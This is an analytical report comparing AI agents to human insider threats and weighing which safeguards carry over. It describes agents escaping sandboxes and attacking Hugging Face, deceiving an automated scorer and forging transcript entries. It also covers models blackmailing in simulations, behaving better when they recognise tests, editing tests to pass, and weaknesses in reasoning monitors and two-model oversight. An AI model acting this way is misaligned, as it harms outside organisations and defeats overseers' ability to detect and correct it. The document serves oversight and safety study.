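Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real or a test. When the model wrote that it was real, it went on to blackmail the executive 55.1 per cent of the time, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was in a test. If recognition causes the restraint, a model's score depends on how often it recognises the test. Call the share of runs in which it does so *s*:

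measured rate = 6.5*s* + 55.1(1 − *s*) per cent.

If the model recognises half of the tests as tests, the measured rate is about 31 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent, the rate falls to 11 per cent, although the model would behave no better in a situation it believed was real.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found experimental evidence that models are less likely to take covert actions when they recognise that they are being tested. They had trained two OpenAI models not to take such actions, which include withholding or distorting information that the user needs. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. But the models often wrote that they were being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this recognition explained part of the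 improvement.

The same problem affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that month. About 13 per cent of the transcripts from one set of automated checks included a remark by the model that it might be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with such remarks, the model misbehaved more in some cases.

In an earlier study, researchers showed models transcripts and asked which came from tests. The best model scored 0.83 on the accuracy index used for the polygraph (0.5 is guessing), and a group of people scored 0.92. Summerfield and colleagues argued in July that picking out test transcripts is not the same as a model knowing about its own situation, just as a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes does not know whether its own computer is indoors. The September study is stronger evidence because it measured what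 models did when they were being tested themselves.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for the public. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. Some of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

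OpenAI let two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. An unreleased research model ran about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

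The investigators mostly inferred motives from the reasoning that the agents wrote before acting. They used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour. They found that 97 had shown interest in how the automatic scorer worked, 89 had been looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 had mentioned helping other agents. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the hidden answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained this way, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

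METR's evidence shows that many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some wrote that it was unethical. One continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Between three and six considered telling a human, but none did. This counts against an earlier suggestion by Fortune (2026), made in July, that the models might not even have considered their work cheating. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and METR's evidence likewise indicates that damage was not the aim.

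The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, all apparently small experiments. Yet the agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes one of the worst examples of deceiving people, in which an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a misleading description.

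OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to impossible tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI also blames training, which makes behaviour more common by rewarding it when a model succeeds. A training run that contributed to the research model reinforced attempts to cheat by probing computer systems, and these became more frequent during the run. Agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages since May.

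These conditions partly resemble the contrived scenarios, since an agent with an impossible task had no honest way to pass. But nobody designed them to provoke an attack, and the agents could have stopped and reported that the task was impossible. Some agents refused to join in. When one asked the others for permission to email a researcher about access to data, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent complied.

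The inquiry had serious limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential material, although METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. The three investigators had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse them. They acknowledge they could not rule out that its analysis was deliberately misleading.

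### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. That is about 1 run in 23,500, but this rate does not measure how readily Claude attacks real targets, since Claude may not have been able to reach one in many of the runs. The models were taking part in hacking exercises, and their prompts said they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests.

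Four of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it did not stop. Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

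Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' aims match what people want). That description is fair for Mythos 5's mistake, although Anthropic also said that the lengths the model went to were not ideal. It fits Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 carried on because it assumed that the real company was part of the exercise, but its account of the four runs describes that reasoning in only two. Anthropic had an interest in the milder explanation, and said it was discussing an outside review with METR.

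Mythos 5's mistake also complicates the findings about test recognition. Claude Opus 4 behaved better in the blackmail study when it thought the situation was a test, but Mythos 5 did something it had called unacceptable in the real world because it mistook the real world for a test. Opus 4.7 was also newer than Haiku 4.5, so a clean record in the blackmail test evidently did not predict a model's behaviour in a hacking exercise.

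### Error, self-interest and intended harm

The distinctions that apply to people help to separate these cases.

| Case | Closest human case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in the 2025 simulation | A self-interested insider protecting a position | The company was fictional, and researchers supplied the goal |
| Mythos 5 | An honest but careless error | The prompt had given it false information |
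| Opus 4.7 | Breaking rules to get the job done | The exercise itself was to break into a computer |
| OpenAI's agents | Cheating for a better score | Many agents risked their own scores to help others |

None of these cases clearly matches a malicious insider, who wants the harm itself. Even the simulated blackmail was a way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. But Hugging Face still had to deal with a break-in, just as a plant still loses uranium if the thief only wants money.

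OpenAI's agents most resemble the missile officers at Malmstrom, who shared exam answers because their commanders rewarded perfect scores. In both cases the organisation's own scoring encouraged the cheating. But the officers wanted promotion, whereas an agent gets no later benefit from a good score because its run ends when it submits its answer. Training may have made pursuing scores something like a habit, which would continue even when the agent gained nothing from it.

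In a post from Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a "major warning shot". A commenter on the post offered the simpler explanation that a system trying very hard to complete its task may find communication, concealment and influence over the scorer useful. This accounts for most of the behaviour without assuming any wish to harm people. It does not easily explain why some agents ruined their own chances of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Some of these agents were under pressure from other agents, and some thought they could no longer pass.

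### Where the comparison with people breaks down

James Reason's test for blame asks whether a colleague with the same training might have done the same thing. Investigators can rarely answer this for a pilot who has died, but the answer is unusually clear in the Hugging Face case. Most of the agents were copies of one model, and of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. This suggests that the training and the conditions explain the attack better than anything particular to individual agents. Yet a few copies refused, so it is unclear whether the model as a whole had an intention.

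Aims also spread between agents. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the message as authorisation. Investigators of a human conspiracy would ask who recruited whom and what each person wanted, but here the recruiter and the recruit may be the same model given different messages.

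Investigators can read the reasoning an AI agent wrote just before it acted, which may help them judge its motive. They had no comparable record in the SilkAir or EgyptAir cases. However, Summerfield and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reaches its answers. In one study they describe, researchers slipped hints into test questions. The models often changed their answers to match the hints, but mentioned them in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. A remark such as "this is outside the task" is therefore good evidence that the agent had the relevant information, but weaker evidence of why it continued.

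*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for a model that has learned the wrong goal without any outside attacker, and compares it to a loyal employee who has absorbed a subtly wrong version of the organisation's aims. The comparison suits an agent that learned to value a passing score above the task. The survey claims that no test before release can detect such a threat, because it defines the threat as a system that behaves well in tests. OpenAI's agents, however, misbehaved during a test, and an internal team had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. The people handling the security problems in early July did not understand how significant this was.

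Investigators can also put a model back in the same situation and change one thing at a time, which they cannot do with a person. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym tests. According to The Decoder, METR wants inquiries to examine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training caused its behaviour. Both questions were outside the scope agreed for the Hugging Face investigation. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack.

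## Which safeguards against human insiders work for AI systems

American government rules on insider threats mostly define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover an AI system with the same access as a cleared employee. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), Pistillo, Stix and colleagues urge the government to close this gap. They argue that an insider needs only authorised access and the ability to do damage, on purpose or not, and that AI models now have both. More than 1.3 million people use GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, and the agents they build there may work with sensitive unclassified data. Pistillo and colleagues call the resulting risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose.

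That describes the harm fairly well, since a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaks it. It is less useful for prevention, because several safeguards depend on people having careers, reputations and friends at work, and an AI model has nothing quite like them.

### For and against the comparison

*Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations* (2026) extends the comparison beyond access. It compares an employee's role to the instructions an agent receives, and an organisation's culture to the training that shapes the agent's general conduct. It predicts that agents, like hurried employees, will take the easiest way round a security rule. This is a research proposal, not a finding, but OpenAI's agents fit it, since their training had rewarded some attempts to cheat.

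One objection is that AI agents combine an insider's access with an outsider's scale. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that they could overwhelm labour-intensive safeguards. For example, a certifying official can interview every member of a missile crew, but could not have interviewed 1,200 agents during their attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's agents looked for ways round their restrictions, which ordinary software does not do. A failure rate therefore describes them as badly as it describes a saboteur. This is the best reason for borrowing from the study of insiders instead of relying only on the ways companies already test and restrict software, and it does not depend on whether a model has motives.

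### Screening

Employers check people's backgrounds because they expect a dangerous person to have left signs in the past. A model has no criminal record, debts or former employers to check, but testers can put it in the same tempting situation thousands of times, which no official can do with a candidate for a missile crew.

This changes the base-rate problem that limits the polygraph. An employer who tests 10,000 people is trying to find the 10 who are spies, whereas a company that tests one model is estimating how often it misbehaves and can repeat any doubtful result. If the model misbehaves in none of 10,000 independent tests, its true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. That still allows up to 300 cases of misbehaviour a year at a company that gives the model a million tasks.

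The calculation holds only if the tests resemble the real work and the model behaves the same way in both. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model that misbehaves in a test may not do so at work. A model that behaves well in a test may also misbehave at work, since some models behave better when they recognise a test.

Small changes in the work can also change whether a model cheats. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the written description, and told them to follow the description. Any model that passed the tests had therefore cheated, for instance by editing them. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the tasks drawn from real software projects but on only 2.9 per cent of short programming puzzles, although the researchers had altered only one test per task in both sets. On another set of puzzles,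 stricter instructions cut its cheating from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. A certificate for GPT-5 would therefore have meant very little unless it named the kind of work and the instructions.

A certificate for one model is also weak evidence about the next. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a small preregistered study, tested three Claude models of the same generation on similar impossible puzzles. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. Neither the developer nor the size of the model would have predicted that order. Each new version therefore needs its own tests, just as each new employee needs a background check.

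One certificate covers every copy of a model, which saves effort but concentrates the risk. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous despite passing the checks. It has about a 1 in 10 chance of employing a dangerous person, and will very rarely employ two. If it instead uses 1,000 copies of one model with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous fault, the average number of dangerous workers is still 0.1, but there is now a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 1,000 are dangerous at once, and otherwise none are. Many safeguards, including the two-person rule, can cope with one dangerous insider but not with 1,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about whole economies, where a fault in one widely used model can spread to everything built on it.

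Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to test models in the setting where they will work, keep monitoring them, and decide in advance which behaviour would disqualify them. A personnel reliability programme does all this for people. Officials could suspend every copy of a model on doubt alone without harming anyone's career, but this would stop all the work the copies were doing.

### Self-reporting and asking for help

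Self-reporting relies on people knowing when they are unfit and saying so even if they lose their work as a result. A model has no salary or licence to lose, but training can still teach it to conceal failures if the people who train it give worse scores to answers that admit them.

Models often admit misconduct when somebody asks. In Ghosh's main study, the three Claude models cheated 55 times. Ghosh asked for a final report each time, and the models disclosed the trick in all 55 reports. One wrote that the code passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". When nobody had asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats, though they may not have been concealing them, since they mostly wrote no text for the user while they worked. The request also invited openness by asking for anything the user should know. Still, asking takes almost no effort, and the models' answers compare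 well with those of the French pilots, many of whom wanted to hide psychological symptoms from their examiner.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a hidden goal and told it to keep the goal secret. The model consistently denied having one. After they trained it on 770 short exchanges in which it said truthfully whether its last answer was right, it almost always admitted the hidden goal, but it pursued the goal as often as before. Because the goal came from its instructions, the experiment does not show that a model would report an aim it had picked up by accident in training.

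OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove a model's incentive to hide misconduct. After the model answers, trainers ask it for a confession that lists its instructions and says whether it followed each one. They score the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it changes the score for the main answer. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line that rewards a wrongdoer for turning himself in and lets him keep what he gained. No airline could offer a pilot such terms, and the closest human arrangement is probably EDF's, which gives unfit reactor staff another post on the same pay.

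In tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. Because that figure is a share of all cases, the share of misbehaviour left unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9 per cent if the model misbehaved half the time and 44 per cent if it misbehaved a tenth of the time. Most of the missing confessions came from a model that had misunderstood its instructions, much as some ill pilots do not realise they are ill. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. The method may also stop working if developers start using confessions to decide which behaviour to penalise, since confessing could then lead to a penalty.

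It is better still if a model asks for help before it does anything wrong. Zhong and colleagues told models that if they found a fault in the task, they could submit a phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run at once. On software tasks whose tests contradicted each other, the cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for its o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The models did slightly worse on ordinary tasks, presumably because they sometimes gave up on problems they could have solved.

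Even one sentence permitting a model to report failure may help. In a pilot study, Ghosh told a much weaker model not to edit the tests and to say so if they could not all pass. It reported failure in all 12 runs. Without the instruction to report failure, it claimed to have finished in 4 of 12 runs, though it disclosed how. These samples are too small for a firm conclusion, and the model was also under more pressure in half of the runs without the instruction.

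OpenAI's agents faced impossible tasks too, and none of them told a human. An explicit way to stop and ask might have changed that. The experiments don't show whether it would have, because their models worked alone on short tasks, with no other agents urging them on. In real work, staff also have to answer the requests, and they may start to ignore them if agents ask too often, just as guards at Y-12 got used to false alarms.

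### Observation

Colleagues can notice what a person does and says but not what the person thinks. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor, usually another model, can read all of it. The monitor has no friendship to protect and no fear of revenge, so it should not keep quiet as Sharif Mobley's co-workers did. Ghosh cites an earlier experiment in which monitors that read a model's reasoning caught two kinds of cheating in programming tasks 95 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for monitors that saw only its actions and outputs.

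This works only as long as the written reasoning is informative. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list what has to be true:

- the model must write out its reasoning, and need to do so for difficult work;
- people must be able to read it;
- it must match the computation that led to the answer;
- the monitor must be good enough to catch harmful behaviour; and
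- reading the reasoning must catch more than watching the actions alone.

A model's written reasoning may be readable without matching the computation behind its answer. The model may have settled on the answer first and then written a justification. It may need to write the words to carry out a calculation they don't describe, or it may encode information in its choice of words. Researchers have a different test for each problem. For instance, they check for hidden information in the wording by paraphrasing the reasoning and seeing whether the model then does worse.

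The leading developers have recently become less confident that they can monitor their models' reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" from earlier models. The model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it is much better at shaping what it writes when it knows it is being monitored. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning is still legible and the model does not spontaneously obscure it. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is slightly better at controlling its reasoning than Mythos Preview was. Anthropic's audits also keep finding some reasoning that does not match what the model did, although its more powerful models have been improving on this measure.

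These are the developers' own tests, and the three companies measure different things with different methods. Davies and Bearman want outside evaluators with deeper access to repeat the comparison, because none of the companies publishes all five measures they propose. A model that can control its reasoning does not necessarily use that ability to hide anything, but an employer who relies on reading the reasoning would want to know quickly if the model started to.

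Trainers can also damage the evidence themselves. If they penalise a model for writing that it intends to cheat, it may learn to keep cheating without writing so. Pilots similarly learned to hide depression and keep flying when rules took away the certificates of those who disclosed it.

An AI system's actions are useful evidence even when its reasoning is missing. Ghosh did not have the Claude models' reasoning, yet an AI judge caught all 55 cheats from the record of the models' actions, and also caught them all from the final reports alone. But the cheats were crude, and the judge came from the same model family. Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on short puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent on larger software projects, which are closer to real work.

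Ghosh's judge also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. In three of them the model had fitted its code to a faulty test, and in the other two it had tried to install software. If the model cheated in 1 run in 1,000, a monitor with that error rate would flag about 25 honest runs for every cheating run it caught, and someone would have to review them all. Monitoring also has to be switched on. Davies and Bearman note OpenAI's statement that its system would probably have caught the Hugging Face agents if it had been running. Whoever receives a warning must also act on it, which Nidal Hasan's superiors did not do.

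### Two-person rules

A two-person rule assumes that the two people are unlikely to go wrong together. Two copies of the same model almost by definition don't meet that condition, and research since 2025 has measured the extent to which different models also go wrong together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. On another set the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found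 the same link between accuracy and shared errors, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes, so a model that reviews a similar model tends to approve errors it would have made itself.

Newer work supports this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5 per cent, although for 98.4 per cent of questions at least one model was right. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows mathematically that when voters share errors, adding more voters never brings the error rate of a majority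 vote down to zero.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent members. For *n* members whose errors have an average correlation *r*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of one model and about 0.40 between different models. At these correlations, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. A simulated market of ten honest copies was no more accurate than a single copy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

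The same correlations can be used in the formula for pairs. Suppose again that each member has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, that an honest partner stops either 90 or 99 per cent of attempts, and that nothing stops a pair in which both members would do harm.

| Who works together | Correlation | Risk per 100,000 if an honest partner stops 90 per cent | Risk per 100,000 if an honest partner stops 99 per cent |
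|---|---|---|---|
| One member alone | – | 10 | 10 |
| Two unrelated partners | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Two loosely connected colleagues | 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Two different models | 0.40 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Two copies of one model | 0.68 | 7.4 | 6.9 |

A second copy of the same model removes only about a quarter of the risk, and making it more vigilant hardly helps. A model from another company removes only about half. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns against assuming that two models are independent because they come from different companies, and recommends measuring how often they fail together.

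The correlations were measured on wrong answers, and nobody has measured one for deliberate harm. That correlation might be higher between copies, since almost all the agents that had spent some hours on the message board joined the Hugging Face attack, though it might be lower if one copy has instructions to look for misconduct. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that new instructions are probably not enough, because when one model writes software, defends it and tests it, the three stages tend to miss the same flaws.

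A human partner is more likely than a second AI to fail in different ways from the first, but people are slow. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one a minute would take a person nearly 1,170 hours, or more than half a working year. A person can therefore be the second member for only a few actions, and the sensible choice is actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending money abroad.

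The person who approves an agent's actions must also be competent, independent and attentive. An approver who does not understand a code change cannot tell whether it is harmful, and one who reads only the agent's own summary has no independent view of what it did. An approver who clicks "yes" 200 times a day will probably stop reading, as Sagan's argument about shirking predicts. A dishonest employee could also use an agent as an accomplice, so whoever sets up an agent should not be the person who approves its actions, for the same reason that Nick Leeson should not have run the office that settled his trades.

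### Access and permissions

Limits on access don't depend on an insider's character, so they carry over to AI systems most directly. Zhong and colleagues tested two such limits. Hiding the tests from the models cut cheating to almost nothing, but the models then did worse on honest tasks because they could no longer check their work. Letting the models read the tests but not change them did not hurt their performance on honest tasks. It stopped much of the cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly edited the tests, but it did not stop models that wrote code to recognise a particular test and return the expected answer. Limits on access restrict what people and AI systems can do, but don't change what they are trying to do.

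On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, joined the National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand in publishing guidance on adopting AI agents. CISA warns in its notice that agents may gain more privileges than anybody intended, behave in unexpected ways, and leave it unclear who is accountable. According to an unofficial summary, *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk tasks. The US military is already taking more risk than its own government's agencies advise, since Pistillo and colleagues describe agents that work with its most sensitive unclassified data and models that run on its classified networks.

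In some ways it is easier to limit an agent than a person. An operator can give an agent an account for a single task and close it minutes later. Doing this for an electrician would be impractical and might offend him. Each agent can also have its own account, which helps after an incident. If 1,200 agents share one password, investigators cannot tell from the log which of them used it. Investigators at Doel had the same difficulty because too many people could have been near the turbine.

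However, agents are better at attacking software locks than most employees are. OpenAI's agents got round restrictions meant to keep them apart and offline. *AI Security Priorities* describes research in which agents with harmless tasks exploited weaknesses and disabled security defences that stood in their way. An operator has to test the limits again whenever a more capable model takes over the work. Simple mistakes also matter, such as the internet connection left open in Anthropic's tests.

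### Records

Separation of duties fails when an agent can edit the log of its own actions. OpenAI's agents put false entries in some of their transcripts, so operators need a record that the agent cannot access.

In Ghosh's system, the computer that hosted the agents signed a log of every command they gave, counted their network traffic, and ran the tests again after each agent stopped. In three runs, Sonnet changed an impossible test so that it would pass, ran the tests, and restored the original in its next step. The final files looked untouched, so only the log showed the change. The network counter also recorded a connection attempt that appeared in no transcript, though a routine software update check probably caused it.

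The log was much less useful for finding ordinary cheating. Automatic rules applied to it caught 27 of the 55 cheats, while an AI judge that read the same record caught them all. Ghosh wrote the logging tool and had expected the rules to catch cheats that the judge missed, so reporting that they did not makes the results easier to trust. It would be sensible to have the judge read a record that the agent cannot change. Such a record would also help investigators who want to rerun a model afterwards, since they need to know exactly what it had seen and done.

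### Punishment and dismissal

Many people behave well partly to avoid losing their jobs or going to prison. An AI agent has no wages or freedom to lose, so by the inspection calculation only guaranteed inspection would deter it.

Ghosh's results are inconsistent with that. Sonnet 5.5 tried the same 60 impossible puzzles several times, each time with a different one-sentence notice at the end of its instructions. The table summarizes the first notice and quotes the other three.

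| Sentence added | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the whole session and look for cheating | 8 |
| "A person will review your work and the test results afterwards." | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

The model did about as well on honest tasks under every notice. None of the notices threatened a penalty, and the most effective one did not mention an observer, which suggests that they worked mainly by reminding the model of the rule. People who fear being caught tend to move their misconduct to where nobody is looking. Ghosh tested whether the model would do the same by offering it a second tool and falsely promising that nobody recorded its use. Sonnet cheated on 4 tasks with this tool available and on 6 without it, and it never used the tool to cheat. The test was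 large enough to rule out a complete return to the original rate of cheating, but it could easily have missed a smaller shift.

These results cover one model and one simple kind of cheating, and a notice may lose its effect on later models. OpenAI's agents knew the attack was outside their task, and many joined it anyway. An operator should still state the rule plainly, because it takes one sentence, but it would be unwise to rely on it as a deterrent.

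Training is the closest equivalent to punishment, because a low score makes the behaviour less likely in future. It works by changing later versions of the model, not by frightening the agent that misbehaved. As with admissions, it can also teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Withdrawing a model is the closest equivalent to dismissal. When OpenAI locked away the research model after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped every copy at once.

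The threat of dismissal can provoke harm, as it did in Anthropic's blackmail scenario and with many of the computer saboteurs. An operator who plans to replace an agent should therefore remove its access before it receives any email about the plan, just as a company should close a resentful administrator's accounts before telling him he is being dismissed.

Deterrence still works on the people who build and use these systems. If a developer has to pay damages for a break-in, its managers have the same reasons to be careful as managers anywhere else. But deterrence requires someone to be clearly responsible for each agent, and according to the notice from CISA and its partners, it is often unclear who is.

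| Safeguard | What it assumes about people | Does an AI system fit? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Dangerous people have left signs in their past | It has no past, but testers can repeat a test thousands of times | Test each version, in the work it will do |
| Self-reporting | People know they are unfit and will say so | Often, if somebody asks and nothing has taught it to conceal | Ask every time, and do not penalise admissions |
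| Observation | Intentions show in what people do and say | Its written reasoning helps, but less reliably in some newer models | Keep checking that the reasoning matches the actions |
| Two-person rule | Partners seldom go wrong together | Copies often do, and different models do too | Use a person for acts that nobody can undo |
| Limits on access | Nothing about character | Yes | Test the limits against each more capable model |
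| Records and inquiry | The culprit cannot alter the evidence | Only if the record is out of its reach | Keep the record on a separate system |
| Punishment | People fear what they could lose | Nothing so far shows that it does | State the rule, and hold a person responsible |
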